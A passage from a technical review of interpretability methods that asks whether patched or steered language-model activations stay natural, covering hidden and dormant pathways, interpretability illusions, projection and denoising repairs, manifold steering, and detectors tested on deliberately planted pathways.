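- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two conditions' average activations to a single activation. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 100 contexts and four word positions.
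- For sparse autoencoders, they compared 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model with their reconstructions.
- For Boundless DAS, they compared 1,000 edited activations with natural ones, in a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters.

In all three cases, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods or their findings wrong. The SAE result is for plain reconstruction, and an edit that adds the reconstruction error back avoids this source of divergence. A large change in a feature's strength can still produce an unnatural state, and Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15.

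*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector to a language model's activations almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces. The same is true of almost any small change, because a model with a limited prompt length can produce only finitely many states. The theorem doesn't show how far the new state is from a natural one, or whether the later layers respond to it differently.

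### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation. If the next layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ has no effect, because $W(h + v) = Wh$. For a nonlinear function $\psi$, such as all the remaining layers together, the equivalent condition is $\psi(x + v) = \psi(x)$ for every state $x$ under study. In the loan model, changing a debt of £5,000 to −£50,000 gives an impossible applicant but leaves the score the same, because debts below £10,000 don't affect it.

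A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a computation that stays inactive on natural inputs but influences the output after an intervention. It is also pernicious if it causes a dormant change, which has no visible effect in the contexts tested but alters the output in others.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. If a layer has weights $W$ and $Wv = 0$ because non-zero terms cancel, adding $v$ to the layer's input is harmless to a claim about the layer's output but not to one about its individual connections. A researcher may add such a vector on purpose, to check that it doesn't change the network's output.

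Another example from Grant and colleagues shows how this applies to ordinary patching. A network decides by the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

and on every natural input $h_1 = h_2$, so these two always cancel. The state $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ gives $y = 1$, and the source state $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ gives $y = -1$. Copying only $h_2$ from the source gives $(1, 3, 1, 1)$ and $y = -1$, exactly the source's output. The experiment supports the claim that changing $h_2$ alone can reverse the decision. It doesn't support the claim that $h_2$ carries the difference between the two inputs, because $h_3$ and $h_4$ do. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in real networks.

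### A patch that works through a silent unit

Their main example needs no cancellation. A state with four activations feeds three units, each of which outputs zero instead of any negative value (the ReLU function):

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The score is $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$. The network answers A if the score is positive and B if it is zero. Each class has two natural states:

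- A: $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, with mean $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$
- B: $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, with mean $(0, 0, 1, 0.5)$

The difference between the means is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Mean-difference patching adds this vector to each B state to turn it into an A:

| State | $h$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
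| Second natural A | $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First natural B | $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second natural B | $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, but the first does so only through $u_3$, which is zero for every natural state. For this input, the first patch therefore relies on a unit that the network never uses for the task. Someone who looked only at the answers would miss this and conclude that the mean difference captures how the network tells A from B.

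The second patch acts through $u_1$, as the first natural A does, so a check for newly active units would not flag it. But $u_1$ is positive here only because $h_4$ is 0.5, a value left over from B that helps the patched state cross the threshold. In both natural A states, $h_4$ is zero.

### Projecting the patch back

Grant and colleagues propose moving the patched state to the nearest point in the convex hull of the natural A states, which is the set of all their weighted averages. With two states, the hull is the line segment between them, and the nearest point to $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$ is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$. At that point $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are all zero, so the network outputs B. They take this to confirm that the original patch worked only because it had left the natural distribution.

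The projected state, however, is the exact average of the two natural A states. If the network answers B even for the average A, a failed patch at that point says little about where the earlier effect came from. The other points on the segment have the form $(\alpha, 1-\alpha, 1, 0)$, and their scores are

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 - \alpha & \text{if } \alpha \le 0.5 \\ 0.5\alpha - 0.25 & \text{if } \alpha > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

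so the network answers A everywhere on the segment except at the midpoint. Both patched B states project to that midpoint.

The hull can contain states that are not natural, so it is a mistake to treat it as the set of natural states. Grant and colleagues define a state as divergent if it lies outside the natural states of its class, so the projected state is still divergent by their definition. Their alternative, projection onto a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states, gives the same midpoint here because the flat surface through two points is a line. An average of a class's members can fall between its separate groups, where no natural state lies. Averaged distances had the same weakness as a measure of plausible inputs.

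The table in the example shows that the first patch uses a silent unit. But the projection doesn't show that the patch would have failed at a natural A state. It would have succeeded at either one, but only because the network already answers A there, so that test would be uninformative too.

### A change that appears only in another context

To show a dormant change, Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number $v$ that represents the context. The three classes now have the scores

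$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + v - 1$$

and the network picks the highest, with ties going to the earlier letter. The first patched B state has $u_3 = 0.5$ and the other units at zero, so A and B tie at 0.25 and the answer is A. But $y_C$ is now $v - 0.5$, and C wins as soon as $v$ exceeds 0.75. On natural inputs $u_3$ is zero, so C can't win unless $v$ exceeds 1.25. In any context between these two values, the patch produces an answer that no natural input would.

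A researcher who tested the patch only with $v = 0$ would see nothing wrong. Ruling out dormant changes would require testing every context, which Grant and colleagues consider infeasible. They recommend reporting any divergence that can affect the later layers and repeating the intervention in different contexts. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), however, labels an unnatural activation harmless if the patch's effect is less than a tenth of the original difference between the runs. This rule would miss any change that is dormant in the context tested.

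### Dormant pathways in subspace patching

Hidden pathways matter most for methods that search for a subspace to swap, because the search can select for them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, build such a subspace from two perpendicular directions of length 1. The disconnected direction $v_1$ differs between the two inputs, but nothing later in the network reads it. The dormant direction $v_2$ would change the output, but it has the same value on both inputs. Patching either alone does nothing. Their combination is

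$$v = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h^* = h + \bigl(v \cdot (h' - h)\bigr)\,v = h + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(v_1 \cdot (h' - h)\bigr)(v_1 + v_2)$$

where $h'$ is the source activation. The difference between the inputs along $v_1$ becomes a movement along $v_2$, and the later layers respond to it.

Their toy network has hidden state $h = (x, 0, x)$ and output $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, so it copies its input $x$ to its output. The first activation is disconnected (it doesn't affect the output), the second is dormant (it is zero on every input), and the third carries the signal. Suppose the original input is 1 and the source input is 5. Copying $h_3$ from the source gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and also an output of $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Neither state is natural, since $h_1$ and $h_3$ are equal on every input. The first divergence is harmless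 because $h_1$ is disconnected, but the second patch changes the output through the dormant $h_2$.

Makelov and colleagues then tested GPT-2 small on indirect-object identification. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes which of the two names came first. One search covered the hidden activations of an MLP, a layer that processes each word position separately. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The other search covered the residual stream, the running total of all components' outputs. The table shows how much patching reduced the logit difference. A reduction of more than 100% means that the average preference reversed.

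| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminates most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly favors the right answer. The residual-stream direction keeps its effect when its disconnected part is removed. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so "connected" there means only that three name mover heads can read the direction.

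### How often this happens, and whether it is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in every MLP that lies between two components that pass a feature along the residual stream. This requires only that some direction in the MLP can write the feature to the residual stream, and that the feature's values can still be distinguished in the part of the MLP's activations that its output weights ignore. In GPT-2 small, the output weights ignore at least 2,304 of the MLP's 3,072 dimensions, so the second condition should be easy to meet. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, which is the best evidence that such a direction need not reflect anything the layer learned.

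Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that these directions will be common but reject the word "illusion". In their view, activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a good representation may include such directions too. They argue that the test of removing the disconnected part can therefore reject a correct direction. In the toy network, the correct direction is $(0, 0, 1)$, and its connected part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this shorter vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full change from 1 to 5.

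That figure depends on not rescaling the vector. Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1, and rescaling $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ to that length makes the output 5 again. But the connected part of the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ points the same way, so it also gives 5 when rescaled. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct one. The test therefore can't identify the misleading direction in the toy network under either convention. This supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion more strongly than their own calculation does. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the output weights act on hundreds of dimensions instead of one.

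Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The MLP patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, and they point out that the logit difference can halve while the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Their example starts near even odds, but the average logit difference in this experiment was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in that difference lowers the odds to about 6 to 1. Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is more damaging. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the direction could simply have learned to produce one answer.

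Later measurements support the view that such effects are common, but most are small. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) used patching of the whole activation as a reference because it involves no training. Across six small models, this reference had no significant positive effect at 4,630 combinations of layer and sentence region, but a direction learned by DAS had one at 4,300 of them. The median of these DAS effects was 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input, and nine in ten were below 43%. Some of these locations may still matter in combination, because the reference patched at most two regions together.

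*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) argues that its patches avoid the problem because its method divides the activations into nearly independent subspaces. Fully independent values can occur in any combination, as the theorem about boxes requires. The method also never selects a subspace for its effect on the output, so it is less likely to find a dormant pathway.

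The disagreement over the word "illusion" is largely about which claim a patch should support. The MLP direction can control which name GPT-2 gives a higher probability, and Wu and colleagues are right that this is a fact about the network. But it doesn't follow that GPT-2 uses the direction to track the order of names in ordinary sentences, and the result with random weights is strong evidence against it.

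### Adversarial examples that nobody can see

A search for a counterfactual input can produce an adversarial example, and DAS can find a dormant pathway, because both methods optimize for a change in the output and may explore states where training did not constrain the network's response. A person can often spot this failure in an image, such as the noisy picture that a classifier labelled a 1 or the swap of a bird's head for legs, but can't tell by looking whether several thousand activation values from the middle of a language model are realistic.

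Measuring the distance to natural activations can't fully replace that judgement. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that swapping one direction never changes a state by more than swapping the whole activation would, yet it can still activate a hidden pathway. The edited state can even be one that the network produces naturally from a different input. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained an edit on the language model Pythia-1B that made a verb's number depend on the subject's gender, so that "The man next to the counter" would continue with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". The edit had a strong effect, although English has no such rule. It linked a direction that separates men from women to an unrelated one that controls the verb.

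The resulting state may look like that of a sentence with a plural subject, which is natural in itself, just as the adversarially altered photographs still showed realistic faces. The mistake is easy to see in "The woman next to the counter are", but much harder to notice when the edit follows a rule that sounds reasonable. Sutter and colleagues found the same kind of link in Llama-3.1-8B for carrying the one in two-digit addition. Their edit could make the model add or drop the carried one, but deleting the two dimensions they had edited lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other components may have compensated for the loss, but being able to change the carry was not enough to show that the model normally computes it there.

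## Keeping edits close to natural activations, and testing whether that helps

Methods for making counterfactual inputs plausible pull them towards real examples, pass them through a generative model, or measure how far they lie from real data. Researchers have now applied all three to activations.

### Pulling a patched state towards natural examples

Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS, the method that learns which subspace of an activation to swap. Suppose a researcher copies the part that represents an income of £60,000 into the run of an applicant with a debt of £20,000. If the swap works as intended, the result should resemble the activations of real applicants with that income and that debt. The average of those natural activations is the counterfactual-latent vector $h_{CL}$. For a patched state $h^*$, the penalty is

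$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \frac{1}{2}\lVert h^* - h_{CL}\rVert_2^2 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{h^* \cdot h_{CL}}{\lVert h^*\rVert_2\,\lVert h_{CL}\rVert_2}$$

The first term is smaller when the two vectors are close, and the second is smaller when they point in the same direction. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{DAS} + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{CL}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{DAS}$ is the usual penalty for outputs that don't match the hypothesis.

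Unlike the early papers on copying image cells and attention heads, the paper by Grant and colleagues cites research on counterfactual explanations, including work that constrains them to the data manifold. Grant and colleagues note that some of those methods project an edited point directly onto the manifold. Their method instead learns which subspace to edit and limits deviations along it.

They tested the penalty with Boundless DAS on a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters. For small values of $\epsilon$, patched activations moved closer to natural ones and the swaps remained as accurate as before. Because the task involves continuous quantities, few inputs in the dataset had exactly the values a swap should produce, so the researchers had to generate a matching input for each swap.

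A second version applies the penalty only to the swapped subspaces and can replace the output term. Grant and colleagues tried it on artificial activations from ten classes, with two features that vary together and 16 dimensions of noise. The earth mover's distance between patched and natural states, measured along the two features, was 0.032 with ordinary DAS and 0.007 with the new loss. Accuracy was almost the same, at 99.7% and 99.9%. Part of the gap in distance may come from how they chose the final solutions, since they kept the most accurate DAS solution but the new-loss solution with the smallest distance.

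The smaller distance helped the subspaces generalize. Subspaces learned with the new loss on one group of classes gave more accurate swaps when tested on another group. Over 30 training runs, each 0.01 increase in distance was associated with a drop of about 0.3 percentage points in accuracy on the other group.

However, an average can be a bad target. In the earlier network with a silent unit, the network outputs B at the average of the two natural A states, so a strong penalty would pull patches towards the wrong answer. This problem doesn't arise in the artificial data because each class forms a single cluster. If no input has the required combination of values, there is no target.

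### Adding noise to an edit and removing it

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, train a generative model on the activations themselves. Their Generative Latent Prior (GLP) is a flow model, like those that some recent counterfactual methods use for images. It repairs an edited activation in five steps:

1. Edit the activation, for example by adding a feature direction to it.
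2. Rescale every coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1 over natural activations, which gives $z$.
3. Mix in random noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t = (1-t)z + t\epsilon$, with $t = 0.5$.
4. Remove the noise in 20 steps, each time moving a little way along the velocity that the GLP predicts.
5. Undo the rescaling and put the result back into the language model.

Luo and colleagues adapted this from SDEdit, an image-editing method that turns a rough edit into a realistic picture. Diffusion-based counterfactual methods also add noise to an image and remove it, but they push the image towards the target class as they do so. Luo and colleagues instead make the edit first and use denoising only to repair the result.

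Increasing $t$ adds more noise, which repairs more of the damage but also erases more of the edit. Dividing $z_t$ by $1-t$ gives $z$ plus noise with a standard deviation of $t/(1-t)$, which is 1 at $t = 0.5$ and 4 at $t = 0.8$. The denoiser can't reliably separate changes smaller than this from noise, so it tends to replace them with typical values.

Luo and colleagues trained GLPs on one billion activations from the middle layers of two Llama models, collected while the models read web pages. They compared the results with existing SAEs, using the Fréchet distance, which measures the difference between two clouds of points from their means and covariances:

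| Measure (lower is better) | SAE | GLP | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, 1-billion-parameter model | 1.99 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Fréchet distance, 8-billion-parameter model | 6.91 | 5.93 | 2.60 |
| Rise in the 8-billion-parameter model's loss | 0.198 | 0.051 | 0 |

The SAE had an advantage in the first two rows because it reconstructed real activations, while the GLP generated new ones from noise. In the last row, both replaced real activations with reconstructions. But the GLPs were much larger, with 3.3 and 3.4 billion parameters to the SAEs' 0.1 and 1.0 billion, and an SAE has to express each activation through a few features. The comparison shows that GLPs model natural activations well, but they don't split activations into readable parts as SAEs do.

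For steering, the two methods can work together. Luo and colleagues added 500 randomly chosen SAE feature directions to the larger model's activations, with and without repair by the GLP. A language model judged how well the generated text matched each feature's description and how fluent it was. At the same fluency, the repaired activations expressed the intended concept more strongly. Some failures of SAE steering therefore come from unnatural activations rather than from choosing the wrong direction.

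A denoiser that isn't given the purpose of an edit can also undo it. In the silent-unit example, the first patched B state, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, is as far from the natural B state $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ as from either natural A state. A GLP trained on the natural states could move it to any of the three. The GLP also processes one word position at a time, so it can't detect when an activation that is natural in itself doesn't fit the rest of the sentence.

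### Following a curve through natural states

The methods above repair or penalise a single edited state. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) plan a whole path. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its activations for each correct answer. The averages for the seven days form a loop in calendar order.

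Ordinary steering moves in a straight line from one average to another, which cuts across the loop. If the days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 154° apart, and the midpoint between them is only 0.22 from the centre, far from any day. Manifold steering fits a smooth curve $s$ through the averages and moves along that instead:

$$\pi(\tau) = s\bigl((1-\tau)u_0 + \tau u_1\bigr), \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

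where $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the positions of the two days on the curve. The curve has the same role as the decoder in the $(t, t^2)$ example, since it turns one coordinate into a coordinated change in many activations. Along it, the model's preferred answer moves from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumps between days that aren't neighbours.

To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities. They then averaged the Bhattacharyya distance, $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$, between each steered output $p$ and the nearest point $q$ on that curve. They also ran the test in reverse. They searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the natural curve, then used $R^2$ to measure how closely those activations followed the fitted curve $s$, with 1 being a perfect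 match.

| Task | Output distance, straight line | Output distance, curve | $R^2$, straight line | $R^2$, reverse search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The reverse search is the more surprising result, because its only target was natural outputs and it still found activations near the curve. But it covered only 32 dimensions, all from the 64 in which the researchers had fitted the curve. A search over all 4,096 dimensions could have found other solutions.

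The method also needs labelled answers and a known order, such as a loop for weekdays and a line for ages. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removes these requirements by training an encoder in which the distance between two activations reflects how different their output probabilities are. A path that is short by this measure avoids unnecessary changes to the output. At the end of the path, the target answer's probability was 1.4 to 5.7 times as high as with the better of the two earlier methods. The outputs along the way were more natural for weekdays and months but less natural for letters and ages. Part of the gain in target probability may come from replacing the whole activation, since the other methods changed only 64 dimensions of it.

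### Flagging distant states

*reward-lens* leaves a patch as it is and measures how unusual the result looks. The library fits a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to a component's activations on ordinary inputs, then computes the Mahalanobis distance of the patched activation $a$:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

This distance from the average gives more weight to directions with little natural variation. The library flags a component if $D$ exceeds 2. That threshold suits a single number better than a long vector, because in $d$ dimensions the average of $D^2$ over natural activations is exactly $d$. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical natural activation has $D \approx 64$, so the rule will flag almost everything unless the library rescales the distance. The library's paper presents the flags as only a partial solution and doesn't test them.

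Under this distance, the middle of the data also counts as the most natural place. On the circle of weekdays, every real day has $D = 1.41$, but the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday, which is not a natural state, has $D = 0.31$ and so scores better than any real day.

### Planting a wrong mechanism

An edited state can be close to natural ones and still change the output through a pathway that stays inactive on natural inputs. In an ordinary network nobody knows which edits do this, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such pathways into four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

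Each planted unit reads the input $x_T$ of a layer after the edit and computes

$$a = \max(0,\; v \cdot x_T - b)$$

where $v$ is a chosen direction and $b$ is slightly above the largest value that $v \cdot x_T$ takes on any of the test prompts. The unit is therefore zero on every prompt, and the model behaves as before. An edit that pushes $v \cdot x_T$ past $b$ switches it on. Liu and Chen used four kinds of pathway:

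- **Silent:** new units that act directly on the output scores.
- **Hijack:** extra input to one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- **Distributed:** extra input spread over 64 such neurons.
- **In-range:** extra input spread over 128 neurons, with each neuron clipped to its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

They ran about 1.4 million edits over 928 configurations of model, task, layer and pathway. The edits included ordinary patches, mean-difference patches of varying strength and several versions of DAS. To find out how an edit had worked, they switched the planted pathways off and ran the edit again. If an edit that had produced the intended answer no longer did, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success.

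### Closeness does not identify the wrong mechanism

Liu and Chen scored each distance measure by its AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success lies further from natural activations than a randomly chosen genuine success. A measure that can't distinguish the two scores 0.5. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted to nearby ones scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. On the verb task, the same measures scored at most 0.62.

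Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent across the two tasks, ranging from 0.28 to 0.82. A test from Grant and colleagues isolates the unnatural part of an edited state, adds that part to other natural states, and checks whether their outputs change. It was just as inconsistent, ranging from 0.23 to 0.87.

Some of the planted units push towards the answer associated with their input direction. Liu and Chen suggest that with such units a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision, while genuine successes often need a larger change. The design contributes to this difference, since the planted units switch on just beyond the natural range and have strong effects. Distance might work better for natural pathways that need a larger change.

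Distance is more useful when the comparison includes failed edits. With those included, the nearest-neighbour measure scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at finding edits whose outcome depended mainly on a planted pathway. But researchers mostly draw conclusions from successful edits, and for those a small distance gives no assurance that the outcome didn't depend mainly on that pathway.

### Testing what happens after the edit

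Liu and Chen's alternative, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at the later layers. For each answer, they record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last word position over ordinary runs that give that answer. They then repeat the edited run with each neuron held within its range for the answer that the edit produced. The score is

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\; \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\bigr)}{\text{median natural } |\mathrm{LD}|}$$

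where LD is the logit difference after the edit and $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clamped}}$ is its value with the neurons held in range. If an edit gives a logit difference of 4, clamping lowers it to 1, and a typical natural difference is 3, then HPC is 1. The edit gained a whole ordinary margin from activity outside the natural range. A change that the later layers ignore gives an HPC of zero, however far it lies from natural states.

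In the silent-unit example, clamping $u_3$ to zero removes the first patched state's entire score, and the answer returns to B. Clamping doesn't change the second patched state because $u_1$ stays within its natural range, so the test doesn't detect the leftover from B that switches $u_1$ on.

The planted pathways gave a similar result. For silent, hijack and distributed pathways, HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on every model and both tasks. As Liu and Chen acknowledge, this is mainly a sanity check, because these pathways work through the kind of activity that clamping removes. In-range pathways are the harder test. A variant of HPC also moves the later activations onto a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural ones, which can detect some unnatural combinations. The table gives the scores for in-range pathways:

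| Model and task | Nearest-neighbour distance | Clamping | Local surface and clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronouns | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, verbs | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verbs | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verbs | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
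| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The local surface helps on the three larger models, but no detector was reliable for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B. The individual scores are also imprecise. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and some scores changed by up to 0.21.

### Optimised edits find the planted pathways

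DAS is especially likely to use a planted pathway because it searches for whatever changes the output. On the pronoun task, when any of the first three kinds of pathway was present during training, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted units. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. A high success rate is then not evidence that DAS has found the model's own mechanism.

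Liu and Chen also prevented DAS from using the 32 main directions of natural variation and the direction it had learned on the unmodified model. This should have left little genuine signal, but DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of pronoun examples with these pathways. At least three quarters of those successes depended mainly on the planted units.

In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in the later layers reduced the share of DAS successes on pronouns that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Unlike the counterfactual-latent loss, this penalty measures closeness to natural activations after the edit has taken effect. It didn't fix the restricted version of DAS, whose remaining successes still relied almost entirely on planted pathways of these kinds, because a penalty can steer the search towards the genuine mechanism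 only if the search is allowed to reach it.

### Are there hidden pathways in unmodified models?

Without planted pathways, ordinary edits showed little sign of working through the wrong mechanism. For full patches, mean-difference patches and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task had an HPC above 1. When Liu and Chen barred DAS in Pythia-6.9B from using its original direction and only one main direction, it succeeded 2,232 times, never with an HPC above 1. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues argued in the dispute over whether such successes are illusions.

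Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one main direction excluded, 49 of the 154 successes on verbs and 10 of the 71 on pronouns had an HPC above 1. These edits pushed normally active neurons outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these edits candidates because clamping can exaggerate an effect if later layers react to it.

The low figures for ordinary edits don't rule out hidden pathways. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80% to 94% of the edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when single units left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of units was unnatural. The edits were also all to the residual stream, whereas the misleading GPT-2 direction that Makelov and colleagues found was inside an MLP.

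### Why some tests need unnatural states

Keeping edits close to natural activations also limits what we can learn from them. If two variables always change together, an edit that changes both together cannot show which one the model uses.

Suppose every applicant's activations in the loan model satisfy $h_1 + 2h_2 = 6$, so people with higher incomes always have less debt. The score $h_1 - 2h_2$ then equals $2h_1 - 6$, which uses only income, and also $6 - 4h_2$, which uses only debt. Because the three formulas agree for every applicant, no number of edits from one natural state to another can distinguish them.

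Copying only the income activation from a source with $h = (6, 0)$ into an applicant with $h = (4, 1)$ gives $(6, 1)$, a state no applicant produces. The resulting score distinguishes the three possibilities because it is 4 under the real formula, 6 if the model uses only income, and 2 if it uses only debt. The counterfactual-latent loss would have no target for this patch, and a GLP would probably move the patched state back to one where income and debt agree.

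Grant and colleagues describe a similar case in which a network uses only the sign of one variable, but the variable's size varies with a second variable. Swapping in a value with the same sign but a different size produces a combination that never occurs naturally, yet the output stays the same. They consider this harmless if the aim is to identify the variables that affect the output. Liu and Chen likewise accept that activity outside the natural range may not matter if the claim is only that a subspace can control the output.

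A hidden pathway can still make this kind of test misleading. Suppose we add a unit $n = \max(0,\; h_1 + 2h_2 - 6.5)$ to the loan model, and it raises the score by $\frac{4}{3}n$. The unit is zero for every applicant, but at $(6, 1)$ it equals 1.5 and raises the score from 4 to 6. The patch now gives exactly the result expected of a model that uses only income.

One way to avoid this is to make a smaller edit. Raising $h_1$ from 4 to 4.4 still gives an unnatural state, but it doesn't switch on $n$. The score rises from 2 to 2.4, whereas it would rise to 2.8 under the income-only formula and stay at 2 under the debt-only one. In a real network, though, nobody knows in advance how large an edit can be before something switches on. Another way is to clamp $n$ at zero, which returns the score at $(6, 1)$ to 4. HPC allows an unnatural edit as long as it doesn't cause unnatural activity in later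 layers that affects the answer. But some later units may respond precisely because two variables disagree, and clamping them would hide part of how the model handles the conflict.

Sometimes a researcher can avoid the problem by finding or writing an input that combines values of the variables that rarely occur together, such as an application from someone with both a high income and a large debt. The model then processes this combination from its first layer onwards, so the test doesn't depend on an activation that no input produces.

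## Moving between edited activations and readable inputs

A counterfactual explanation that lowers an applicant's debt by £10,000 is easy to understand. An edited activation is a list of numbers, and a researcher who knows that the edit changes the output may still not know what the edit means. Some methods therefore turn an edit inside a model into text that shows its effect. Others start from two readable prompts and use patching to find where in the model the difference between them affects the output.

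### Turning an edited vector into text

Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues translate edits into what they call string counterfactuals. As Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) describe in *Intervention Lens*, the method has three steps:

1. Encode a short text $s$ as a single vector, $\mathrm{enc}(s)$.
2. Change a concept in that vector with an editing function $f$, for example from male to female.
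3. Turn the edited vector back into text with an inverter, a language model trained to reconstruct texts from their vectors.

The result is $s' = \mathrm{enc}^{-1}(f(\mathrm{enc}(s)))$. The inverter writes a first guess, encodes it, compares the new vector with the target, and uses the difference to write a better guess. It repeats this until the two vectors are close enough or it reaches a limit.

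Avitan and colleagues applied several edits to short biographies. LEACE removes the information that a linear classifier could use to tell men's biographies from women's. MiMiC shifts the vectors of one group so that their mean and covariance match the other group's. One biography describes Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer who appeared on a list of "Super Lawyers" for 2017–2018. After the MiMiC edit, the text refers to "Ms. Wax" and "her peers", gives the year as 2016, and adds areas of practice, including bankruptcy and family law.

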